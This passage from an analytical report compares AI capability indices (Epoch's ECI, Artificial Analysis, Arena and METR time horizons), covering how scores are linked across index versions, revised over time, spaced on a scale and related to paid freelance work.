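| All four | | | +18 | 1.38 |

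Adding the differences gives a rise of 18 points, or about 25 points a year. The leading models of September 2026 would then score 73 + 18 = 91 on the version 3.0 scale. Multiplying the ratios gives a rise of 38% and a score of 73 × 1.38, or about 101, which is impossible on a scale that ends at 100. Adding the changes in log odds, which can never take a score past 100, gives 85.

The first method assumes that a one-point gain represents the same improvement in every version of the index, and the second assumes this of a percentage gain. Both assumptions have little support, because a model can gain a point on an easy test or a hard one. The third method corrects for the ceiling on scores but treats the whole index as a single test.

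The answer also depends on the linking model. MEO Advisors' *AA Intelligence Index* (2026) lists scores from 7 June, just before version 4.1 replaced version 4.0. Comparing them with the new scores shows that some models lost twice as much as others:

| Model | Version 4.0 | Version 4.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 60.2 | 55 | −5.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.4 | 56 | −5.4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 51.5 | 44 | −7.5 |
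| MiniMax M3 | 54.7 | 44 | −10.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 57.2 | 46 | −11.2 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 53.8 | 42 | −11.8 |

Using Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview as the link instead of Claude Opus 4.8 increases the total rise from 18 points to 24. The frontier gains 7 points on version 4.0, from GPT-5.2 to Gemini, and 14 on version 4.1, from Gemini to Claude Fable 5.

The choice matters at the September change too:

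| Model | Version 4.1.1 | Version 4.3 | Change | Total rise with this link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 61 | 53 | −8 | 14 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 62 | 50 | −12 | 18 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 63 | 51 | −12 | 18 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 66 | 53 | −13 | 19 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61 | 47 | −14 | 20 |

Leading models make the best links for a series that describes the frontier. In June, the top three all lost about 5 points, which supports using one of them as the link. In September, the leaders' scores changed by different amounts, so an average over several models would be safer than any single one. The first link is also uncertain. If the score of 73 belonged to Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 48 on version 4.0, the total rise would be 20 points instead of 18.

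Every reasonable way of linking scores across the June and September changes shows a rise, but its size ranges from 14 to 26 points, or about 20 to 36 points a year, depending on the links used. Rounding could shift the result by up to another 4 points in either direction, because the calculation uses eight whole-number scores.

### What price statisticians do differently

Statistics offices have a similar problem with consumer price indices, which track the cost of a basket of goods and services. The basket has to change when, for example, people stop renting videos and start paying for streaming. To link two baskets, statisticians price both in the same period. If the old index is at 120 in that period and the new basket starts at 100, then when the new basket rises to 103, the linked index is 120 × 1.03 = 123.6.

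Multiplication works for prices because they have a true zero, which test averages lack, so a 3% rise means the same in pounds or in dollars. Price statisticians also link whole baskets of products, so one unusual product has little effect, but a link through a single AI model depends on that model's particular strengths.

A statistics office changes the contents of a price index mainly to follow what people buy. Artificial Analysis replaces tests partly because models have mastered them, and the new tests are ones on which models can still improve. A linked index therefore always draws on tests near the stage where scores rise fastest, and tends to show faster progress than any fixed set of tests would over the same period. Price indices can have a milder form of this problem, because new electronic products often fall quickly in price soon after they go on sale.

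The Progress Index that Artificial Analysis launched with version 5 avoids chain-linking by estimating capability on one continuous scale, as Epoch does.

### Why old ECI scores change

The ECI has no breaks between versions, but its past is less fixed, because each refit can shift old scores, as Epoch AI acknowledges. Two vintages, meaning the scores as published on two different dates, show how large the shifts can be. The first column below comes from Epoch AI's December 2025 analysis and the second from data that Epoch AI downloaded on 1 September 2026:

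| Model | December 2025 | September 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 152.03 | 153.31 | +1.28 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 153.99 | 153.06 | −0.93 |
| o3-pro | 148.75 | 147.51 | −1.24 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 140.45 | 142.99 | +2.54 |
| GPT-4 | 125.80 | 126.19 | +0.39 |
| Llama 3-70B | 119.12 | 122.56 | +3.44 |
| DeepSeek Coder 1.3B | 51.73 | 62.85 | +11.12 |

Most of these changes are small compared with the uncertainty in the scores. GPT-4's 90% interval in December was 18 points wide, and its score moved by less than half a point. The largest revision is for a very weak model, far below the two anchors that fix the scale. Part of that revision may also come from different data, since the December fit included models from before 2023 and the September fit did not.

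Small revisions can still change the order of the top models. In December, Gemini 3 Pro was 2 points ahead of GPT-5.2, so GPT-5.2 didn't count as a record. By September, GPT-5.2 was slightly ahead.

Revisions to the index also affect the measured growth rate. The same eight reasoning models set records between September 2024 and November 2025 in both the December version and the later September version. A straight line through their scores rises by 13.5 points a year in the December version and 12.6 in the September version, so the revision alone reduced the measured rate by about 7%.

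The anchors may have changed. At launch, Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* set GPT-5 at medium effort to 150, but in the December table GPT-5 at high effort has that score. If high effort would have scored one point more than medium on the original scale, the 20 points between the anchors would now cover what used to be 21, and every yearly rate would fall by about 5%.

Corrections to the trend analysis have mattered less. After publishing the December study, Epoch changed how it fitted the two joined lines. This changed the ECI slopes by about 0.1 points a year and moved the estimated date of the acceleration by one day.

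November's switch to a Bayesian method changed the stronger models' scores by about a point on average, so its effect on the growth rate depends on which scores rose and which fell. If the changes were unrelated to release date, the slope would barely change. If the line through the reasoning models rose by a point at its newest end and fell by a point at its oldest, the slope would increase by slightly more than 1 point a year, because the series covers only 21 months. Epoch's published rates of 6 and 14 points a year come from the September data, before the switch.

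## Where the indices agree and disagree about the pace

The ECI frontier gains about 14 points a year. The top Arena rating has gained 61 to 68 points a year since GPT-4, and the Artificial Analysis index gained about 15 points in six months of 2026. METR publishes doubling times instead of points. A point means something different on each scale, so these rates can't be compared directly, and Arena's larger number doesn't imply faster progress.

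### Two common currencies

One solution is to express the gap between two models as time, by dividing it by the frontier's yearly gain on the same index. On the ECI, Claude Fable 5 is 3.8 points above GPT-5.5, which is a little over three months of progress at 14 points a year. But the result depends on the rate used, and at the 6 points a year of non-reasoning models, the same gap would be almost eight months.

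The other solution is to measure gains in multiples of a jump between two well-known models. Ho and colleagues suggest the jump from GPT-4 to GPT-5, and place o1-mini about half a jump above GPT-4. The full jump is 23.8 points in the scores that Epoch AI used in September 2026. Claude Fable 5.2, at 174, is 24 points above GPT-5. The frontier has therefore advanced by about one more jump in 15 months, compared with 29 months for the jump from GPT-4 to GPT-5.

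Ho and colleagues point out that people have only vague intuitions about how much models differ, which weakens this method. Few people could say what tasks a system two jumps ahead of today's could do. Neither method corrects an uneven scale.

### The same models on three indices

Models can be compared fairly only if they were scored on the same version of each index. The table below uses Gemini 3 Pro instead of GPT-5, which came out three months earlier, because Gemini 3 Pro has scores on all three indices. "Average progress" means the average pace from GPT-4 to Claude Fable 5 on the same index. Arena's figures are ranges because the ratings of some older models are known only approximately. A dash marks a missing value.

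| Index | Models | Time between releases | Gain in points | Share of the jump from GPT-4 to Gemini 3 Pro | Months of average progress | Faster than the early span? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECI | GPT-4 to GPT-4o | 14 months | 2.6 | 10% | 3 | |
| ECI | Gemini 3 Pro to Claude Fable 5 | 7 months | 9.4 | 35% | 10 | yes |
| ECI | GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5.2 | 15 months | 24 | about 90% | about 26 | yes |
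| Arena | GPT-4 to GPT-4o | 14 months | 37 to 102 | 20% to 51% | 7 to 18 | |
| Arena | Gemini 3 Pro to Claude Fable 5 | 7 months | 11 to 23 | 5% to 13% | 2 to 5 | probably not |
| Arena | Gemini 3 Pro to Gemini 4 Carbon | 11 months | 34 to 46 | 16% to 26% | 6 to 9 | probably not |
| Artificial Analysis 4.0 | GPT-4 to GPT-4o | 14 months | – | – | – | |
| Artificial Analysis 4.0 | Gemini 3 Pro to Claude Fable 5 | 7 months | 17 | – | – | – |

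On the ECI, the 14 months after GPT-4 brought only three months' worth of average progress, while the seven months after Gemini 3 Pro brought ten months' worth. The contrast would be smaller if the first period started from a different model, because GPT-4 was itself a large advance and its score is uncertain.

Arena shows no such speed-up in 2026. It may show an earlier one, between GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Pro, depending on GPT-4o's exact rating. The highest rating rose about twice as fast after GPT-4o as before it if GPT-4o's rating is at the low end of its range, but no faster if it is at the high end.

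The Artificial Analysis index can't show a change of pace here, but its gaps between models can still be compared with the ECI's. The next table shows how far five models trailed Claude Fable 5 on each index in June 2026. For both indices, the gaps are converted to months using the frontier's pace from Gemini 3 Pro to Fable 5.

| Model | Behind on Artificial Analysis 4.0 | Behind on the ECI |
|---|---|---|
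| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.5 points, 1.4 months | 4.8 points, 3.4 months |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.7 points, 1.9 months | 3.8 points, 2.7 months |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.7 points, 3.0 months | 7.9 points, 5.6 months |
| MiniMax M3 | 10.2 points, 4.0 months | 14.7 points, 10.4 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 13.4 points, 5.3 months | 13.2 points, 9.4 months |

Both indices put Fable 5 first, but the other models are roughly 1.5 to 2.5 times as far behind in time on the ECI. Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro trail by nearly the same number of points on both scales, but a point on version 4.0 represented much less time than a point on the ECI.

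### Three kinds of disagreement

Indices can disagree about which model leads. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest ECI, while Gemini 4 Carbon led Arena's text ranking, 25 points ahead of Fable 5.2. That lead equals nearly five months of progress at Arena's average pace. Such disagreements are weak evidence about the yearly rate, because the best models are usually close together. Ho and colleagues found the top ten models of late 2025 within about 0.2 units of each other on their scale, or less than five months of progress.

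The indices can also differ on the size of a single jump. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 both score 150.0 on the ECI. METR (2026) estimates time horizons of 214 minutes for GPT-5 and 320 minutes for Opus 4.5, a lead of about two and a half months at the pace METR measured. With its earlier set of tasks, METR had estimated 138 and 289 minutes, a lead of almost six months. The confidence intervals overlap heavily in both cases, so the two time horizons could be equal.

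The most important disagreement is over whether the yearly pace has changed. EconoTimes reports METR's finding that progress on Anthropic's internal index has been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it was before. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the interval around that estimate as roughly 1.3 to 3 and the baseline period as March 2024 to October 2025. Epoch, by contrast, describes the reasoning frontier since September 2024 with one straight line.

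Part of this disagreement comes from whose models are counted. Straight lines fitted to the record-setting models in Epoch's September data give these slopes:

| Models included | March 2024 to autumn 2025 | Autumn 2025 to June 2026 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All companies | 16.5 points a year | 18.3 points a year | 1.1 |
| Anthropic only | 13.2 points a year | 18.9 points a year | 1.4 |

Anthropic's progress sped up more than the frontier's, and the ratio of 1.4 is within METR's interval. But Anthropic's best model was 3.4 points behind the leader in October 2025 and was in first place the following June, so some of the extra speed came from catching up. The public data also leave out Anthropic's unreleased models and everything after August 2026, so a ratio of 1.9 is still possible.

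### From ECI points to time horizons

Ho and colleagues linked their capability scale directly to METR's time horizons. They took the models that had both scores, fitted a formula to about 60% of them, and tested it on the rest:

time horizon in minutes = exp(3.69 × C − 4.58)

C is capability on the paper's original scale. The R² was 0.85, so the formula accounted for most of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. Single benchmarks were usually worse predictors. GPQA Diamond reached 0.75, and the median for the 18 benchmarks with enough data was 0.62. FrontierMath reached 0.97, but with only about ten models. Predictions from SWE-bench Verified had a negative R², which means they were worse than guessing the average horizon for every model.

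The formula also converts growth rates. A gain of 0.55 units a year multiplies the horizon by exp(3.69 × 0.55), or about 7.6, each year. The doubling time is therefore 12 × ln 2 / ln 7.6, or about four months, although the paper's main text gives it as around five. Given the uncertainty in the 0.55, the doubling time could be anywhere from 3.4 to 5 months. On the public index, one doubling of the horizon corresponds to about 4.5 ECI points.

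METR's own doubling time depends on the starting year. These are the estimates it published in January 2026, with the ECI gain that each would imply:

| Models released since | Doubling time | Equivalent ECI gain |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 8 points a year |
| 2023 | 131 days | 12 points a year |
| 2024 | 89 days | 18 points a year |

The middle estimate, with an interval of 107 to 161 days, is close to the four months implied by the ECI. It also explains why some news reports give a different doubling time from METR's first paper. Newsroom America, for example, attributes a four-month doubling time to the original plot, but the 2025 paper reported seven months, measured from 2019.

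The match between METR's pace and the converted ECI pace is weaker evidence than it looks. Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to METR's horizons, so it would give a doubling time close to METR's whatever unit the ECI used. The more informative result is that one straight-line relationship covers models from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5:

| Model | ECI | Horizon predicted from the ECI | METR's measurement |
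|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 126.2 | 5 minutes | 4 (2 to 7) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 141.8 | 51 minutes | 60 (32 to 106) |
| Claude Opus 4 | 143.0 | 61 minutes | 101 (58 to 170) |
| o3 | 147.1 | 115 minutes | 121 (74 to 201) |
| GPT-5 | 150.0 | 181 minutes | 214 (117 to 480) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 150.0 | 180 minutes | 320 (170 to 729) |

Every prediction is within METR's interval, though the intervals are wide.

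Epoch AI dates the acceleration on the ECI to April 2024, when the pace rose by 90%, and on METR's measure to October 2024, when it rose by 40%. If the logarithm of the horizon followed the ECI exactly, both would have accelerated on the same date and by the same percentage. Either the relationship is only approximate, or at least one of the estimates is off.

The METR estimate is sensitive to the choice of tasks. When METR enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, a 26% faster pace. This change is more than half the size of the acceleration Epoch found, and it comes mostly from different tasks and random variation between runs.

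Horizons predicted from the ECI also describe METR's kind of task, not work in general. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared them with OpenAI's and Google's data on how AI performs in their own research and engineering. With models matched, the predicted horizons for tasks completed 80% of the time were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. For the September 2026 frontier, the prediction was 26.7 hours, while OpenAI's central estimate was about 12 minutes.

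Some of that gap is expected. METR explains that its tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, while most jobs depend on background knowledge and on other people. The human times come from skilled people who were new to the task, so an employee who already knows the work might need less time. But Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than it would have on METR's trend, so the disagreement extends to the pace.

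### Why the indices disagree

**Mix of tests.** METR's tasks are mostly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, while the ECI also covers subjects such as images, games and general knowledge. Ho and colleagues found signs that Anthropic trains its models more heavily for code. That fits the horizons above. Claude Opus 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 exceed their predicted horizons by about 65% and 80%, while OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 exceed theirs by less than 20%.

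The mix of tasks can also change the slope. METR's new tasks lowered the time horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the trend steeper. METR suspects that the new tasks have a slightly different spread of difficulty. Outside software, METR has found similar exponential trends but very different horizons, which suggests that pace varies less between subjects than level does. That pattern may not always hold, since Epoch's WeirdML index showed no acceleration.

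A test with too few hard tasks can compress the gaps between strong models or make them very uncertain. The gaps are very uncertain on METR's January suite, where the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. At one doubling every 131 days, that range covers about 16 months of progress, while the model's 90% interval on the ECI covers less than three months.

More long tasks would narrow METR's interval but add another source of error, which is uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more and estimated the rest. ErnestScribbler found that accounting for people's failed attempts would raise the horizons by 28% to 47%.

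Two models of the same generation can score very differently depending on how long they reason. GPT-5.5 Instant, a version for quick answers, has an ECI of 143.6, which Epoch's reasoning trend reached in February 2025. GPT-5.5, released less than two weeks earlier, has an ECI of 158.7, which the trend reached in March 2026. The gap between them equals 13 months of frontier progress.

Publishers differ in how many tokens they let a model use. Artificial Analysis lets reasoning models write as much as their developers allow, but limits other models to 16,384 tokens. METR sets token and time limits, then checks whether those limits were too tight for the model. An index that gives newer models a larger allowance will show a larger gain than it would if every model had the same one.

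The software that connects a model to its tools also affects its scores. When METR reran its old tasks on new testing software, o3's horizon fell from 94 minutes to 78, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 to 164. Both changes are within the margins of error, but METR also found a statistically significant drop in o3's task scores.

From Claude Opus 4.6 to Claude Fable 5, the ECI rose by 7.5 points, or about six months of progress, while the Arena text rating rose by one point. Arena voters reward only the improvements they notice, whereas the ECI uses benchmarks scored against answer keys, where any correct solution counts.

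Artificial Analysis uses both answer keys and AI judges, so its index falls between the two approaches. METR's results suggest that the choice of grading method also affects agents' scores. Success rates dropped substantially when its researchers graded the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests. An index based on automatic tests could therefore overstate the pace of useful progress if models improve faster at passing tests than at producing work people can use.

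The indices use some of the same data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. Anthropic's index includes Epoch's public scores. GPQA Diamond and a version of Terminal-Bench were in both the ECI and version 4.0 of the Artificial Analysis index, so a company that trained its models for those tests would have raised its scores on both indices.

Indices with no tests in common can still share a bias. Epoch and METR both rely heavily on tasks that a computer can grade, so the ECI and METR's time horizon could both show an acceleration in 2024 even if other abilities improved at the old pace. Arena depends least on automatic grading, but its ratings from that period are too imprecise to show whether the acceleration was general.

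## Whether one yearly growth rate is meaningful

A growth rate in points per year assumes that general capability is one quantity and that every point is the same amount of it. The disagreements between the indices cast doubt on both assumptions. An index built from software tasks could rise faster than one built from image tasks because the two abilities grow at different speeds, and even a single ability has no obvious unit that would make every point equal.

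### The search for a general factor

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others, and he proposed a single general ability, g, to explain it. Researchers have since looked for an equivalent in AI, with models as the test-takers and benchmarks as the tests. Many use principal component analysis. The first component is the weighted sum of test scores that accounts for as much of the variation between models as possible, and each later component does the same for the variation that remains. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that in people, the first component typically accounts for 40% to 60% of the variation in test scores.

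Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, describes how Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto turned the idea into a forecasting tool in 2024. They reduced many benchmark scores to a few components and used these instead of model size to predict results on other tasks. The components can serve that purpose without corresponding to real abilities, as long as they predict well.

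Other early studies disagreed about the number of factors. Burnell and colleagues found three in 2023: reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling. Ilić and Gignac found one leading factor in 2024. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) found that a single factor fitted leaderboard scores, although some tests had more in common than that factor could explain. These included MMLU and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, probably because MMLU also contains mathematics.

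Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applies principal component analysis to the data behind the ECI. Epoch kept benchmarks from 2023 onwards and models with at least eight scores, and estimated missing scores from the five most similar models. The first component accounted for about half the variation and gave similar positive weights to a wide range of benchmarks. The second was barely distinguishable from what random data would produce, and the rest looked like noise.

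Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, also found a general factor in the scores of 156 models on 10 benchmarks. The other studies differ a good deal in size and in how much of the variation the largest factor accounts for:

| Study | Models | Tests | Share of variation from the largest factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
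| Epoch AI | those with at least 8 scores | benchmarks from 2023 onwards | about 50% |
| Kearns | from the OpenLLM Leaderboard | 19 | 72% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |

The percentages aren't directly comparable. Kearns's figure is a share of the variation that the tests have in common, which excludes variation specific to each test. Krakauer used only five tests, two of them in mathematics, so a high figure is less surprising than it would be across dozens of varied benchmarks. Still, every study in the table found one factor much larger than would be expected if the tests measured unrelated skills.

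### Why a common factor doesn't imply a common speed

Suppose AI models improve at programming four times as fast as they improve at interpreting images:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 10 | 30 | 50 | 70 |
| Images | 10 | 15 | 20 | 25 |

The two rows are perfectly correlated, so one factor accounts for all the variation. Researchers usually rescale each test to the same average and spread before they look for factors, which removes the difference in growth rates. An index that weights the two abilities equally would rise by 12.5 points a year, while one that gives programming three-quarters of the weight would rise by 16.25.

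In Krakauer's data, one common factor accounts for 90% of the variation across the five tests, but MMLU scores rose by about 9 percentage points a year while scores on MATH, a set of competition problems, rose by about 34. Part of that difference comes from the tests themselves, since MMLU scores were already high and had less room to rise. The common factor would look the same whether the difference came from the tests or from the models.

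Much of the correlation between benchmark scores arises because newer models are better at nearly everything. Epoch AI warns in *Benchmark scores are well correlated* that correlations are especially high when the scores span many years, since models released years apart differ on almost any task. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 across 17 benchmarks. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category and 0.68 for pairs in different categories, so subject matter made little difference.

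To remove the effect of time, Krakauer fitted a straight line to each test's scores by release date and analysed how far each model was above or below the line. The largest factor then accounted for 77% of the variation, down from 90%. So even among models released at the same time, those that do better on one of these five tests tend to do better on the others.

Model size also raises the correlation between tasks, because a larger model trained on more text improves at many of them together. Kearns analysed 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning problems, and found an average rank correlation of 0.64 between tasks. The average fell to 0.48 after he allowed for the number of parameters in each model. That abilities grow together is no reason to expect them all to grow equally fast.

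### Where models specialise

The index's prediction errors appear to differ between companies. Claude models did better than predicted on software repair and worse on images, while Google's models show roughly the reverse pattern. Gemini 2.0 Flash, for instance, did worse than predicted on the software test. Ho and colleagues consider this weak evidence that the two companies train for different strengths.

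Epoch's second component fits that account. It gives positive weights to tests in which a model operates a computer or works as an agent, and negative weights to tests of video, visual physics and very hard mathematics. Epoch called it "Claudiness" because the five models with the highest values were all Claude models, while the five with the lowest were all from OpenAI. Epoch thinks this slightly favours the view that companies have to invest in each domain separately to make progress in it. If one underlying ability drove performance in every domain, Anthropic's work on programming should have made Claude exceptional at advanced mathematics too.

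A model family's relative strengths can change over time. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) compares each Claude model's general ECI with separate indices for software engineering and mathematics. Most generations did better in software engineering than their general score would suggest, and worse in mathematics. But the mathematics scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 were within a point of their general scores, a smaller gap than for earlier models. If the gap is really closing, Claude's mathematics score has recently grown faster than its general score, so a single growth rate can't describe both.

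Krakauer looked for groups of related tests by removing the common factor and correlating what remained. MATH and GPQA, which both require difficult reasoning, still correlated at 0.59, and GSM8K and the programming test HumanEval at 0.53. Correlations between the two groups were mostly negative. The average over all pairs was −0.24, but this means little. When five tests contribute about equally to the common factor, the remainders for each model must add up to roughly zero, which alone produces an average correlation of about −0.25. The grouping is more informative, though it comes from only 19 models.

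Krakauer also suggests that the general factor has weakened since reasoning models arrived. On four tests, the factor explained 92% of the variation among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, and 64% among those released after September 2024. The later group contains only four models, so Krakauer treats the decline as provisional.

A factor can only summarise the tests that go into it. Haznitrama and colleagues gave ten models, mostly from 2025, three tests that psychologists use on people. In one, the test-taker searches a set of boxes for hidden tokens and should avoid reopening boxes needlessly. The models could see a full record of their earlier moves. GPT-5 scored 0.63 out of 1 with only an image of the boxes, and 0.99 with an image and a text description. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 0.41 on the easy image version, with large differences between three identical runs. Eleven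 people averaged 0.98 when they had the same kind of record. The best models matched or beat people on the text versions, so an index made mainly of text benchmarks would not show this weakness or any progress in overcoming it.

The choice of tests matters less if an index draws on many of them. Ho and colleagues dropped random sets of benchmarks 100 times and recalculated the yearly gain each time. The results ranged from 0.43 to 0.64 units, or about 10 to 15 ECI points, with a median almost equal to their main estimate. But if the whole collection leans towards mathematics and programming, nearly all its random subsets will too. Similarly, *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that 20 benchmarks with the same trend might provide only about as much evidence as three independent observations.

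### The same ranking with different growth

Even if every ability moved together, the yearly rate would depend on how an index spaces its scores. Suppose the best model scores 100 in the first year, 110 in the second and 120 in the third. Each row below applies one formula to all three scores:

| Formula | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Yearly gains | Apparent trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 100 | 110 | 120 | 10, then 10 | steady |
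| x² / 100 | 100 | 121 | 144 | 21, then 23 | slight acceleration |
| 100 × 2^((x − 100)/10) | 100 | 200 | 400 | 100, then 200 | doubling every year |
| 100 + 10 × √(x − 100) | 100 | 131.6 | 144.7 | 31.6, then 13.1 | slowdown |

All four formulas give the same ranking for models that score 100 or more, so a user who knew only that ranking would have no reason to prefer one row to another.

The argument applies to the acceleration on the ECI. Epoch fits a line with a bend at April 2024, rising by 8.3 points a year before the bend and 15.5 after it. If each point below the bend represented about 1.9 times as much capability as a point above it, the same models would show steady progress.

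METR's time horizon is roughly an exponential transformation of the ECI, and it gives odd results when read as an amount of capability. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* gives horizons of 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for its successor, Opus 4.6. If these were amounts of capability, one upgrade would have added more than all AI research up to Opus 4.5 combined. The essay treats this as implausible and argues that people also take exponentially longer over harder tasks, so exponential growth in horizons might correspond to steady growth in ability.

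Intuition doesn't clearly support the ECI's spacing either. Epoch AI intends equal rises to be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. When Ho and colleagues included older models, the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 was 0.6 units and the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was 1.0, although many people had found the earlier step more impressive. Ho and colleagues suggest that the many models released between GPT-4 and GPT-5 may have made that step feel gradual, or that the early scores may be unreliable because data are scarce. The essay's author thinks such a mismatch should be expected when a scale's spacing comes from a modelling assumption.

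### How the S-curve sets the spacing

The spacing in Epoch's equation comes from the assumption that scores on every benchmark follow the same S-curve, apart from differences in difficulty and slope. On this curve, a rise from 80% to 94% represents about as much capability as a rise from 50% to 80%. On a straight line from 0% to 100%, the first rise would represent less than half as much as the second.

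Ho and colleagues found that a straight line matched the scores about as well as the S-curve did, although the Akaike and Bayesian criteria slightly favoured the S-curve. Fit alone is therefore not enough to choose between them. They didn't give a yearly rate for the straight line, so their check doesn't show how much the rate depends on the shape.

A different curve would probably have little effect on the broad trend. The essay's author expects it to change the gaps between particular models more than the overall picture, and found a correlation of about 0.97 between ECI scores and simple ranks. A more drastic step would be to let each benchmark have its own curve shape and assume only that better models score higher. This method, called Mokken scaling, ranks the models but doesn't measure the distances between them, so it can't produce a growth rate.

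The shape of the curve can even affect how many abilities there seem to be. Using raw scores, Kearns found a dominant factor that accounted for 72% of the shared variation. When he converted the scores to a logarithmic scale like the one in Epoch's equation, the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 37% and 14%. Adding model size to the analysis barely changed this split, so the dominant factor broke up mainly because of the new scale, even though Kearns had built his method to separate ability from size.

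Benchmarks also changed at about the same time as the models. Epoch's method should distinguish steeper slopes on new tests from faster progress, but it can do so only by assuming that the curve has the same shape on old and new tests. According to the essay, benchmarks released from 2024 onwards were about 1.5 times as steep as older ones. Many of them test mathematics, programming or multi-step reasoning, which are the strengths of reasoning models. Part of the acceleration in 2024 could therefore come from tests that suited the new models unusually well.

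METR's data might contain a similar effect. Its easiest tasks are single software actions that take people seconds, and most of the others are longer projects. Progress speeds up once models complete about a quarter of the tasks, which is roughly where the short tasks end. This explanation would also fit WeirdML, a single test with a shallow slope throughout and the only measure in Epoch's April 2026 study that showed no acceleration. The author calls the evidence far from conclusive. Steeper benchmarks would produce the same pattern if AI really had accelerated and Epoch's method had handled the change correctly.

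### What the defenders of a single rate reply

Epoch AI accepts much of this criticism. It warns that other things people care about may not rise linearly with the ECI, and it relies on changes in the slope rather than the slope's size. In *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer*, Epoch AI calls ECI trends very useful for detecting an acceleration, but admits that an acceleration would be easier to interpret if an ECI point translated into something concrete, such as revenue.

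This reply addresses the arbitrary unit but not the spacing. If all the steps on a scale are twice as large, every rate doubles and the ratio between two years stays the same. If only the upper steps are larger, the ratio changes, so an apparent acceleration could come from the scale alone.

ECI scores account for most of the differences in METR's time horizons, which are not part of the index. This is the index's best support and good evidence that it measures something real, but it can't show how the scores should be spaced, because a transformed index would predict the horizons equally well with a suitably transformed formula. The ECI has a simple straight-line relationship with the logarithm of the horizon, which counts slightly in favour of Epoch's scale. It would count for more if METR didn't assume the same S-curve as the ECI when it estimates the horizons.

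Some measures of speed don't depend on how an index spaces its scores. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 have almost identical ECI scores, and Opus 4.5 came out three and a half months later, so that is how long Anthropic took to match OpenAI's model on any scale that keeps the order the same. Similarly, if one company takes 10 months to get from the level of one known model to that of another, and a rival takes 15, no such change of scale can reverse the comparison. Lags and catch-up times still depend on errors in the scores and the mix of tests, but they are safer to quote than the claim that the frontier moved faster this year than last.

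### A test against paid work

The Remote Labor Index is one check on whether ECI points correspond to useful work. It uses real projects from freelancing platforms, and people compare the AI's work on each with a human professional's. The score is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good. When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for GPT-6 Astra.

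The first row below uses the ECI frontier of October 2025 as a stand-in for the best agent's own score:

| | ECI | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Best result in October 2025 | about 150 | 2.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 169 | about 21% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 174 | 41.3% |

Both measures put the three in the same order and show large gains, but they differ greatly on the relative size of the steps. Each of the first 19 ECI points came with about one more percentage point of successful projects, and each of the last 5 with about four more. Someone who pays for freelance work would have noticed much more change over those last 5 points than over any earlier 5.

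Epoch's equation allows for this, because in it scores rise slowly near zero and faster later. An S-curve through the first and last rows has a slope of 0.14 and predicts 26% for GPT-6 Astra, reasonably close to the actual 21%. Two points always determine such a curve, so the middle row is the only test of it.

The equation would have been much less useful as a forecast, because nobody could have known the slope in October 2025 from a single score of 2.5%. Even a perfect forecast that the ECI would rise 24 points by November 2026 would have implied very different results depending on the slope. AI would do 15% of these projects acceptably if the slope were as shallow as WeirdML's, and 80% if it were as steep as ARC-AGI's.

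Results like these have a clearer meaning than index points because a client would pay for a completed project, but they still depend on which projects the test includes. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* considers economic measures the least bad summary of AI progress, because what people will pay for an upgrade shows what it is worth to them, whatever it does to "capability". *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* also prefers measures such as economic impact and willingness to pay, but notes that they are slower to appear and harder to collect.

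### A scale built from human abilities

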